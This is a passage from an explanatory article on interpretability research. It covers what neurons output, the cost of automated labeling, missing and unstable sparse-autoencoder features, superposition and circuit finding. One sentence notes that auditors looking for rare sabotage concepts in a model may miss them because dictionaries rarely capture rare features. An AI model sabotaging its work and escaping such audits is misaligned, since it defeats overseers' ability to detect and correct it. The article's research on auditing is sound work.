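Turning up a unit also shows what it can do, which may differ from what it normally does. Intervention scoring limits this problem by starting from text where the feature is already active. The output test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues lacks this safeguard and can force a feature for bird species to a high value in the middle of "I think that". A description could pass this test and still be wrong about the feature's usual role.

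### The neuron that adds "John"

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap re-examined three reasons why researchers had given up on neurons: a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be scattered over many neurons. They did this by studying neurons' effects on the model's output, using the J-lens to turn a neuron's output vector into a list of words.

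One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the output toward "John", because the tool is John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is traditionally attributed to John. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic. An existing automated description, written from text that activates the neuron, doesn't mention John.

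The sign matters for the same neuron because its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds −w. A researcher who projected w onto the vocabulary without checking the sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result is much stronger than anything the input-based scores suggested, but it is narrower than a count of neurons that, like this one, have mixed inputs and a single effect. It doesn't cover neurons that add one concept when their activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. And if the full-stop neuron adds one to a count of sentences, its output vector may matter a great deal while the J-lens lists nothing readable for it.

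Shone and Dunlap's result is in some tension with the vocabulary channels, which suggest that many neurons hold several concepts. The two results can probably both be true. The search for channels runs up to 50 times on each vector and is designed to find minor components, while Shone and Dunlap asked whether a neuron's contribution contains two unrelated concepts. Several channels could belong to one subject.

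For the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. If meanings changed from layer to layer, someone tracing a computation would have to reinterpret outputs at every layer, and the words a neuron in layer 10 promotes would be little help in predicting how a neuron in layer 20 responds to it. A shared vocabulary is also plausible because all layers read from and write to the same stream.

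On the third objection, both studies found that changing a model's answer usually requires changing many neurons. Huang and colleagues took this as evidence against explaining neurons one at a time. But if those neurons generally represent related concepts, as Shone and Dunlap found, people can still interpret the separate paths by which a model recalls a fact. The later study's argument seems more convincing, though it does not establish how the paths combine.

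### Effects that depend on several units

The contributions of different neurons simply add up in the residual stream, but the response of later layers to the total isn't a simple sum. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to the input of a later neuron that computes

activation = ReLU(input₁ + input₂ − 1)

The later neuron's activation is 1 when both earlier neurons are on and 0 when either is off. Testing the two separately therefore attributes the whole effect to each, and the results add up to 2 when the real effect is 1. If either neuron alone were enough, as in the "Paris" example, separate tests would give a total of 0. The same description of what each neuron adds could be correct in both cases.

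*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives a real example of neurons working together. It identifies 28 neurons in one layer of a Llama model whose output vectors write to the part of the residual stream that represents the answer to an addition problem. They make up only 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons, but when the researchers switched off all the others, accuracy on addition fell only from 95% to 86%. Each of the 28 fires at regular intervals as the sum increases.

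For example, one such neuron might fire on even sums and another on sums that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Each has a short, accurate description, but neither neuron alone determines the answer. If both fire, the last digit must be 2. A researcher could work this out from the two descriptions, but would still have to discover that the model combines the neurons in this way.

People can work this out for 28 neurons. Large models use many more, about 286,000 per token in the largest Gemma 3 model that inneratom-ai tested. Even if 99% of them each add a single readable concept, studying outputs one at a time doesn't reveal which neurons interact.

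A map of effects drawn from the weights alone would include many connections that go unused, so researchers also have to observe which units are active together on real text. The direct influence of one unit on another is the product of the first unit's output vector and the second unit's reading vector, which researchers call a virtual weight. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that many virtual weights may be accidents, because so many units share the stream that their vectors have to overlap. Two units that never interact on real text can therefore have a large virtual weight between them. Anthropic's researchers had already observed in Claude 3.5 Haiku that many virtual weights go unused across millions of tokens, because the two features are never active together.

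## How many units there are, what explaining them costs and what is left out

A catalogue of a whole model needs an entry for every unit. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model Meta released in 2024, has 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters and about 1.3 million neurons, the latter based on numbers inneratom-ai reports.

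For still larger models, a rough formula will do. A gated neuron has three weights for every dimension of the residual stream, two for reading and one for writing, so

neurons ≈ weights in the MLP layers / (3 × dimensions of the stream)

A model with a trillion parameters, nearly all in MLP layers, and a residual stream of 7,000 dimensions would have about 48 million neurons. Cammarata reports that neurons look similarly clean in open models of about this size, such as Kimi K3, though his percentages come from a much smaller model. He describes the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately, which doubles the number of entries.

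Researchers set the number of learned features when they choose the size of the dictionary. OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million features on GPT-4. Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI safety. Each of these covers only one place in the model. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open set of dictionaries for Gemma 2, covers every layer. Paulo and colleagues estimate that its features for the two smaller Gemma 2 models would need tens of millions of explanations. For Llama 3.1 70B or 405B, they expect hundreds of millions, if not billions. The 405B model has 126 layers, so three dictionaries per layer, each with a million features, would contain 378 million features in total.

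Many of those entries would be near-duplicates. Paulo and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on neighbouring layers of the residual stream are highly similar, so researchers could probably reuse many explanations across layers.

### What a label costs

The cost of explaining and scoring N units is

cost = N × [ Eᵢₙ·pᵢₙ + Eₒᵤₜ·pₒᵤₜ + c × (Sᵢₙ·pᵢₙ + Sₒᵤₜ·pₒᵤₜ) ]

The explainer reads Eᵢₙ tokens and writes Eₒᵤₜ. Each of the c scoring calls reads Sᵢₙ tokens and writes Sₒᵤₜ. The prices per input and output token are pᵢₙ and pₒᵤₜ.

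In July 2024 EleutherAI measured about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per explanation, and 778 input tokens and 12 output tokens per scoring call, using detection or fuzzing. GPT-4o mini then cost 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. At those prices, explaining a million features cost about $160, and one scoring call per feature added $125. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, the explanations cost $3,400 and the scoring calls $2,540.

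EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. These totals seem to include only one scoring call per feature. With Claude, explanations cost $3,400 per million features and one scoring call for each feature adds $2,540, which comes to about $8,900 for 1.5 million features. Each call covers five passages, so testing an explanation on 100 passages takes 20 calls. That would raise the Claude total to about $81,000, of which $5,100 would pay for the explanations.

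So checking the labels costs much more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues priced the tests for 100 passages per feature, which comes to these amounts per million features:

| Test | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $5,880 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | $6,760 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | $187,000 | $2,191,000 |

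They also tried an even cheaper test, embedding scoring, at about $500 per million features. A small model turns the explanation and the passages into vectors, and a good explanation's vector should be closer to those of passages that activate the feature than to those of the other passages.

Fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than simulation, the most expensive test. When people rated how well 81 explanations fit the text, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection and 0.32 with embedding scoring. Simulation is hard to justify at these prices, although anyone who switches to fuzzing has to fix the marks that Chen found could give away the answer.

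In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, did more work on each unit to get better descriptions. They described the positive and negative activations of every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B separately. A fine-tuned GPT-4o mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each sign. A small simulator, which they fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, then picked the candidate that best predicted the activations.

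The explainer read 50,791 million tokens and wrote 595 million. At 30 cents per million read and $1.20 per million written, the formula reproduces the bill:

50,791 × $0.30 + 595 × $1.20 = $15,951

Running the simulator took 2,891 GPU hours and cost another $5,174, which brought the total to about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. A human expert needed 3.6 minutes per description. At that speed, describing both signs of every neuron would take about 55,000 hours, or some 30 years of full-time work. The expert's descriptions also scored slightly lower on the 100 neurons compared, with an average of 0.55 against 0.61 for the automated ones.

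More candidates give better descriptions, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Fine-tuning helped more. The fine-tuned explainer needed 50 candidates to reach a score that would have taken the original GPT-4o mini about 150.

At 4.6 cents each, explaining the 48 million neurons of the trillion-parameter model would cost $2.2 million, and explaining a billion learned features would cost $46 million. These figures exclude the cost of running a large collection of text through the model to find the passages, but one run is enough for all the units.

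### Cheaper models and costlier explainers

These are 2024 prices. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Over the 26 months from October 2024 to December 2026, that compounds to a factor of

13^(26/12) ≈ 260

On this trend, Transluce's $21,000 cost would fall to about $80, and the $2.2 million for the trillion-parameter model would fall to $8,500. Both figures are probably too low, because the trend partly reflects small models learning to do what only large ones could do before, and Transluce's explainer was already small. If the price has fallen only tenfold, the costs are $2,100 and $220,000. A large AI company could easily pay any of these amounts.

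The savings disappear if researchers use them to buy better explanations. *NeuronScope* (2026), which has several agents work on each neuron, reports a significantly higher correlation with the real activations than single-pass methods achieve. An agent usually rereads its whole record before each new step, so if every round adds t tokens, R rounds require it to read

t × R(R + 1) / 2

tokens. Take an agent that works for 20 rounds and adds 2,000 tokens in each. It reads 420,000 tokens, which at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2024 price of $3 per million comes to $1.26 per unit, before counting anything it writes. That is about 370 times the price of a one-shot explanation from the same model. For 48 million neurons, the bill would be about $60 million. Providers charge less for text that a model rereads, and prices have fallen since, but thorough experiments on every unit of a very large model are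 still a project for a company rather than a university group.

As a compromise, EleutherAI suggested labeling every unit with cheap methods and using agents for the cases that need more attention. If one unit in a hundred goes to the agent in this example, the average cost per unit rises by only 1.3 cents.

For learned features, somebody also has to train the dictionary. An autoencoder with n features on a stream of d dimensions has about 2dn weights, and training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

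operations ≈ 12 × d × n × tokens

OpenAI used 40 billion tokens for the 16 million features of GPT-4. The width of GPT-4's stream is not public, but if it is 10,000 dimensions, the formula gives 7.7 × 10²² operations. This computation would cost about $300,000 on A100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, at the $1.79 per hour that Choi and colleagues paid.

This estimate is crude and covers only one layer, and code that skips inactive features would reduce it several-fold. At the 2024 prices above, GPT-4o mini could explain all 16 million features for $2,600, and Llama 70B could score them with both detection and fuzzing for about $200,000. Neurons need no dictionary, which Choi and colleagues list as one advantage of working with them.

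### Why labels are the cheaper part

A label describes one unit, but most of what a model does depends on how units combine. The number of pairs among n units is

n(n − 1) / 2

One million units form about 500 billion pairs. If explaining a pair cost as much as one GPT-4o mini explanation did in 2024, labeling the million units individually would cost $160 and explaining all the pairs would cost $80 million. For 48 million neurons, the pairs would cost about $184 billion. Explaining groups of three would cost far more, since one million units form about 167 quadrillion of them.

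Nobody would test every pair of units, because most pairs are unrelated. Calculating the direct connections between units is easy. In a model with a stream of 5,000 dimensions, a single chip could calculate all 500 billion of these virtual weights in about a minute. But many of the weights arise only because so many units share the stream's limited dimensions, and the weights alone don't show what two units compute together. Most of the effort goes into finding the combinations that matter on real text and testing an explanation of each.

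Choi and colleagues found that their neuron descriptions, even when readable, were too much data for a person to use directly. They built an interface that groups the neurons relevant to a question, but it sometimes fails to produce informative groups. They also say that their method describes what the neurons represent and does not explain how the model reaches its decisions.

Researchers have to repeat much of this work for each new model. In 2024 *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers correlated the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently fired on the same inputs. A catalogue of neuron explanations for one of these models would therefore be mostly useless for another. However, the criterion is strict,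 and two neurons could have similar functions without meeting it.

Dictionaries are also built for particular models. Gemma Scope covered Gemma 2, and Google DeepMind (2025) released a second suite that December. Neuronpedia hosts separate dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, among others.

Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning a model reuses functions that its neurons acquired in the original training. If that holds generally, a company could keep most of its neuron labels when it fine-tunes a model and check only the neurons that changed. It would still have to start again after training a new model from scratch.

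### How many neurons one token needs

To explain why a model wrote a particular word, one needs only the units that mattered at that point. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons that is in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They repeated Goodfire's test of switching off the weaker neurons, but capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and looked for the smallest share of neurons that could be left on.

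In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The other three families of dense models (those without separate experts) show the same pattern:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per tenfold growth in parameters |
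|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 4.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 3.7× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 2.7× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.8× |

The last column puts the families on a common scale, since Gemma 3 covers a hundredfold range of model sizes and Granite only a fourfold range. The number of neurons needed per token grows more slowly than the model in every family, but the rates differ a lot. If we extrapolate from the largest Gemma model, a dense model with a trillion parameters would need about 3 million neurons per token at Gemma's rate and about 700,000 at Granite's, and either is too many for a person to read through.

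The number of possible pairs of neurons rises much faster than the number of neurons. The smallest Gemma model's 14,000 neurons form about 98 million pairs, and the largest model's 286,000 form 41 billion.

Some of the rise may come from the way inneratom-ai set the limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller amount and a stricter limit. The test also ranks neurons by how strongly they fire, and ranking them by their effect on the output might show that fewer are enough. Answering a question about one behaviour should also take fewer neurons than reproducing all of the model's predictions.

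Mixture-of-experts models, the type Goodfire tested, are harder to interpret on this measure. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons of Goodfire's model together, it needed 12% of them to stay within the limit. Expert neurons look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens the router sends them. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not hold for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself and inneratom-ai has not repeated the check.

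### What the catalogue leaves out

Even with every entry explained, a dictionary covers only the part of the activations that it can rebuild. To measure what is missing, researchers replace the real vectors with the rebuilt ones, run the rest of the model and see how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report the result as

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss with the rebuilt vectors, and L₀ is the loss when zeros replace the vectors. Using zeros damages the model so much that L₀ is very high, which makes almost any autoencoder look good. For example, if L is 2.0, L_SAE is 2.3 and L₀ is 12, the loss recovered is (12 − 2.3) / (12 − 2.0), or 97%.

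Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposes a more telling measure, which is the amount of training compute that would produce an equally bad model. Scaling curves relate a model's loss to the compute C used to train it. A rounded version of DeepMind's well-known Chinchilla curve is

L = 1.7 + A / C^0.15

The constant 1.7 is a floor that the loss can't get below with any amount of compute, and A is another constant. In the made-up example, the model's loss is 0.3 above the floor before the replacement and 0.6 above it afterwards. Doubling this excess corresponds to dividing the compute by 2^(1/0.15), or about 100. With the autoencoder that recovers 97% of the loss, the model therefore has the same loss as one trained with about a hundredth of the compute.

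Bushnaq found that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into the residual stream usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. That result came from inserting an autoencoder at a single layer, and anyone studying circuits has to insert them at several. Leo Gao broadly agreed in a reply, while Neel Nanda cautioned that it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model. The estimate is two years old, and newer autoencoders may do better.

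By the same measure, the neuron results also look less reassuring. If a model's loss is 2.0, a 2.9% rise takes it from 0.30 to 0.358 above the floor, which on the rounded curve equals cutting the training compute to about a third. Setting the weaker neurons to zero does much less damage than those autoencoders did, but a model whose predictions are "almost unchanged" may still have lost some abilities.

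The loss also says little about how many concepts a dictionary has missed. Bushnaq points out that an autoencoder might capture only half or even a tenth of a model's features and raise the loss by just a small fraction of a unit. This can happen because a few concepts are very common and most are rare. Suppose a model has 100 million concepts and the k-th most common one occurs in proportion to 1/k, as words roughly do in ordinary text. A dictionary with the 10 million most common concepts would then cover

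(ln 10⁷ + 0.58) / (ln 10⁸ + 0.58) ≈ 88%

of all occurrences while missing 90% of the concepts.

Training does little to make a dictionary learn rare concepts, as the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues suggested. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens that OpenAI used for GPT-4's dictionary. This matters for safety because some of the concepts an auditor most wants to find, such as a rare kind of sabotage, are unlikely to be common in the training text.

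A larger dictionary can catch more rare concepts, but the explainer then has fewer example passages for many of the features. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, about 30% fired fewer than 200 times, compared with around 10% in a dictionary of 16,000. Their explainer uses 40 passages per feature, and collecting that many for a feature that fires once in 100 million tokens would require running 4 billion tokens through the model.

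A list of neurons covers every neuron in the MLP layers, but its descriptions leave a lot out. Goodfire found much of a neuron's influence in the top 3% of its activations. Over 10 billion tokens, that is still 300 million activations, while Transluce's explainer used 10 to 20 of the strongest passages. Choi and colleagues observed that the behaviour they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activations, which their descriptions might not cover.

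## Neurons, learned features or groups: which unit to explain

A model has a fixed number of neurons, but researchers choose how many learned features their dictionaries contain. If a model has natural parts, as an animal has organs, explaining those parts would describe the model. If it has none, a catalogue of parts describes one of many ways to divide the model, and another team could divide it differently and get equally good scores.

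*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a canonical set of units as one that is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). Researchers first hoped that neurons would meet this standard, and later that a large enough dictionary of learned features would.

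### Dictionaries of different sizes

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. In a 2023 example cited by Leask and colleagues, one feature fired on base64, a way of encoding data as text. A larger dictionary had three features in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

A larger dictionary can add new information as well as split existing features, so the choice of dictionary size affects more than the level of detail. Leask and colleagues found this by moving features between dictionaries for GPT-2 small that had from 768 to 98,304 entries. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduced the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary had been missing that information. If the error rose, both dictionaries already represented the same information, and the combined one counted it twice.

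Small dictionaries are incomplete as well as coarse. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smallest dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the larger dictionary's increase.

Large dictionaries have the opposite fault, because the sparsity penalty favours merging concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six entries needs two of them to reconstruct a blue square, but a dictionary with nine can have one entry for each combination and needs only the "blue square" entry. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the merged dictionary would have 10,000 entries instead of 200, and none of them would show that the model represents colour and shape separately.

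To look for such merging, the team trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 entries, on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. This second autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of its entries. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. GPT-4o mini, given only descriptions of the entries, picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

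However, the pieces explain only 55% of the variance in the directions. "Famous German scientist" also fits Max Planck, so the unexplained part may be what makes the feature specific to Einstein. The experiment shows that features in large dictionaries overlap heavily with more general ones, but not that they contain nothing else.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right and recommend choosing one to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, but their results give no reason to expect that more entries would help, since enlarging a dictionary fills the gaps but worsens the merging.

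### Features with hidden exceptions

The sparsity penalty also causes feature absorption, as with the mathematics feature that stays silent on algebra. A small example shows why training favours it. Suppose that s is the model's direction for "starts with S" and t is its direction for the word "short". They are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activation on "short" is

x = s + t

A dictionary with one feature for each of the directions s and t rebuilds x perfectly using two features, each at strength 1, so its penalty is proportional to 2. A dictionary whose "short" feature points along (s + t)/√2 also rebuilds x perfectly, but it uses only that feature, at strength √2, so its penalty is proportional to about 1.41. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, whose "starts with S" feature fires on "sand" and "seven" but not on "short".

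*A is for Absorption* (2024) distinguishes absorption from ordinary splitting with a small classifier that predicts a word's first letter from only k features. If two features predict "starts with L" much better than either alone, the concept has split, perhaps into capital and lower-case L. Splitting does little harm because both halves are easy to find, but absorption is worse because the explainer is never shown the exceptions. Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher rates of absorption, so a larger dictionary may contain more features with exceptions that nobody has listed.

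### Different runs on the same data

A canonical set of units should not depend on the random weights from which an autoencoder starts training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on identical data in an identical order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

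The two runs shared 42% of their features for dictionaries of about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, but only 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Features that appear in only one run can still have good explanations. One such feature fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. Its closest available partner in the other run fires on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair to show a contrast, and shared features score higher on average. But a high score does not show that the same feature would appear in another run.

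Overlap also depended on the autoencoder's design and was higher for the older ReLU design. Earlier studies had found more than 90% of features in common between ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2, though those dictionaries were smaller. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind used the same random seed for all of Gemma Scope, so similarities between its dictionaries for neighbouring layers may come partly from the shared starting point.

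Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which features fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated for each feature the share of other runs that contained a similar direction. This share averaged about 75%. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the encoder weights did not have to match.

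Removing the unstable features did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The descriptions of unstable features were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

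This is encouraging for anyone who wants a dictionary of the model's most important concepts. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because unstable features fire less than half as often as stable ones, and a measure of average damage gives little weight to rare features.

Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features result from an arbitrary choice of axes. If activations fill a three-dimensional region evenly, one run may describe it with three perpendicular directions and another run with three different ones. If one of the second run's directions lies midway between the first run's three, its similarity to each is only 1/√3, or 0.58, so it counts as missing even though both runs cover the same region. They found that unstable features from different runs do span similar regions. But these regions have an effective dimension of 59–65% of the stream's, compared with about 80% for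 stable features, so knowing which region a feature lies in doesn't narrow it down much.

More training data may not settle which unit to explain. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that dictionaries can behave alike without containing the same features.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. Language models represent the days of the week as a ring, so that day k, counting from Monday as 0, sits at roughly

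(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

The first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday, so telling the days in each pair apart requires the second coordinate. Rotating by two-sevenths of a circle moves any day forward by two, which is useful for answering questions like "What is two days after Saturday?".

A sparse autoencoder can cover the ring of days of the week with seven features, one for each day, and an explainer can label all seven correctly without showing that the days form a cycle. Another sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the ring equally well with a different number of features at other angles, which is one reason to expect training runs to disagree. The natural unit to explain here seems to be the plane that contains the ring.

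*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions whether a direction has a fixed meaning. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions, and that a larger activation along a direction means more of the concept. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that made common language models do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found two vectors that each steered towards one task, but whose sum steered towards a third, unrelated task.

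Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, and a model may never produce such activations by itself. He anticipates this objection and replies that nobody has defined which vectors are natural. He points out that rings are a milder exception, since a linear readout still recovers the day. His experiments don't show how often a unit's meaning changes with its strength, but they are a good reason to test a description at several strengths before relying on it for steering.

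### Whether the neurons are in superposition

Neurons avoid the problems of size and starting point, because the architecture fixes their number and everyone who examines the same model finds the same ones. But single neurons are still the wrong units if the MLP layers store more concepts than they have neurons. Anthropic's researchers took this view in 2023, writing in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that the MLP layer "likely uses superposition".

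Linsefors, writing about well-trained models near their full capacity, disagrees about the neurons but not about the residual stream, which must compress far more information. Llama 3.1 8B has 112 neurons for each of the 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, and all the neurons write to that stream.

Her argument about noise can be made concrete with a rough calculation. Suppose 100 concepts are active in a stream of 4,096 dimensions and their directions are random. When a neuron checks for a concept that is absent, the others add noise with a standard deviation of

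√(100 / 4,096) ≈ 0.16

If the neuron ignores anything below 0.5, noise will trigger it about 0.07% of the time. Now suppose the concepts also overlap among the 14,336 neurons of a layer, which adds a second source of noise:

√(100 / 4,096 + 100 / 14,336) ≈ 0.18

The false alarm rate more than triples, to about 0.24%, and later layers build on the errors. A model could use extra neurons to correct them, but Linsefors doubts this would be worth it, presumably because it would use up neurons that superposition was supposed to save.

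One toy model seemed to show that such compression works, because it appeared to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the gain to a flaw in the set-up that accidentally mixed the inputs together in the training targets. When the researchers removed the mixing, the gain disappeared.

A more recent experiment does produce superposition among neurons. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and let only the eight strongest stay active on any token. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. A typical neuron in the narrow layer drew 80% of its activity from about 150 neurons in the wide one. One narrow-layer neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and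 expressions of time after "upon".

So MLP neurons can store concepts this way when a narrow layer has to copy a layer eight times as wide. A model trained on text has no wide layer to copy and may learn fewer or different concepts. Linsefors's claim is about such models, and the evidence from them supports it more. Shone and Dunlap, for example, rarely found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once.

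### Other reasons for a neuron to look polysemantic

A neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. In the simplest case, the concepts lie along axes that are rotated relative to the neurons. Suppose two neurons represent French text with activations of (1, 1) and computer code with (1, −1). The first neuron fires on both, even though there are no more concepts than neurons. Adding the two activations gives 2 for French and 0 for code, and subtracting the second from the first gives 0 for French and 2 for code. Someone who knew the right rotation could therefore separate the concepts exactly, without a larger dictionary.

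A neuron can also look polysemantic because of the way the network does a calculation. A layer that can only add numbers and apply a fixed function to the result can multiply x by y using

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

A neuron that helps compute the first square fires when either x or y is large because it responds to their sum. A researcher who varies one input at a time will find what look like two separate triggers.

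Sometimes a neuron's triggers look unrelated because the explainer lacks the concept that connects them. A neuron that tracks entropy in a physical system would respond when the system warms up and when two separate gases mix. Anyone who hadn't studied thermodynamics would list these as unrelated triggers. Cammarata's recursive generalization can also produce a mixed list of triggers.

These cases need different remedies. A sparse autoencoder targets superposition, a rotation is enough for the French and code example, and the entropy neuron needs only a better description. A researcher can't tell from a low explanation score which remedy to use.

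### How researchers find a circuit

Perhaps the right unit is a group of neurons that work together. Korznikov and colleagues give an example from their small model, which learned from children's stories. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. To find the circuit responsible, they ranked neurons by how much each affects that probability. They then added neurons to a candidate circuit, keeping several promising candidates at each step, and checked two ratios:

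faithfulness = P(eat), with only the circuit left on / P(eat) in the full model

completeness = P(eat), with only the circuit switched off / P(eat) in the full model

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 (lower is better, despite the name). A circuit of 11 neurons scored 0.95 and 0.2. The circuit alone gives "eat" a probability of about 0.93, and the model without the circuit still gives it about 0.20, so neurons outside the circuit can partly support this prediction.

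The circuit is easy to follow. Neurons in the first layer detect "for", "something" and "to". Others represent a named character and hunger, and neurons in the later layers promote verbs and "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons with a faithfulness of at least 0.95, and the median size was 12 neurons.

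Arora and colleagues showed, in work Transluce reported in November 2025, that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful. Researchers had built circuits from learned features partly because they assumed that neuron circuits in ordinary models would be too large to be useful. inneratom-ai's much larger counts of neurons per token don't contradict that finding, because a circuit has to reproduce only one behaviour.

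A circuit found in this way is still specific to a particular prompt or task. The 11 neurons account for "eat" after this sentence, but the model may use other neurons for a different sentence about hunger. A circuit also depends on the units it is made of, so it can't be more canonical than they are.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition looks for groups without assuming any units in advance. It splits a model's weights, which stay the same, whereas an autoencoder splits the activations, which change with every token. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the aim is to find components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any given input.

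Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a new version of the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads one direction, V, from the matrix's input and writes one direction, U, to its output. Training keeps the remainder Δ small. The weights one neuron uses to read from the stream are also a piece of this kind, so the method could return the neurons themselves if they were the best way to divide the matrix.

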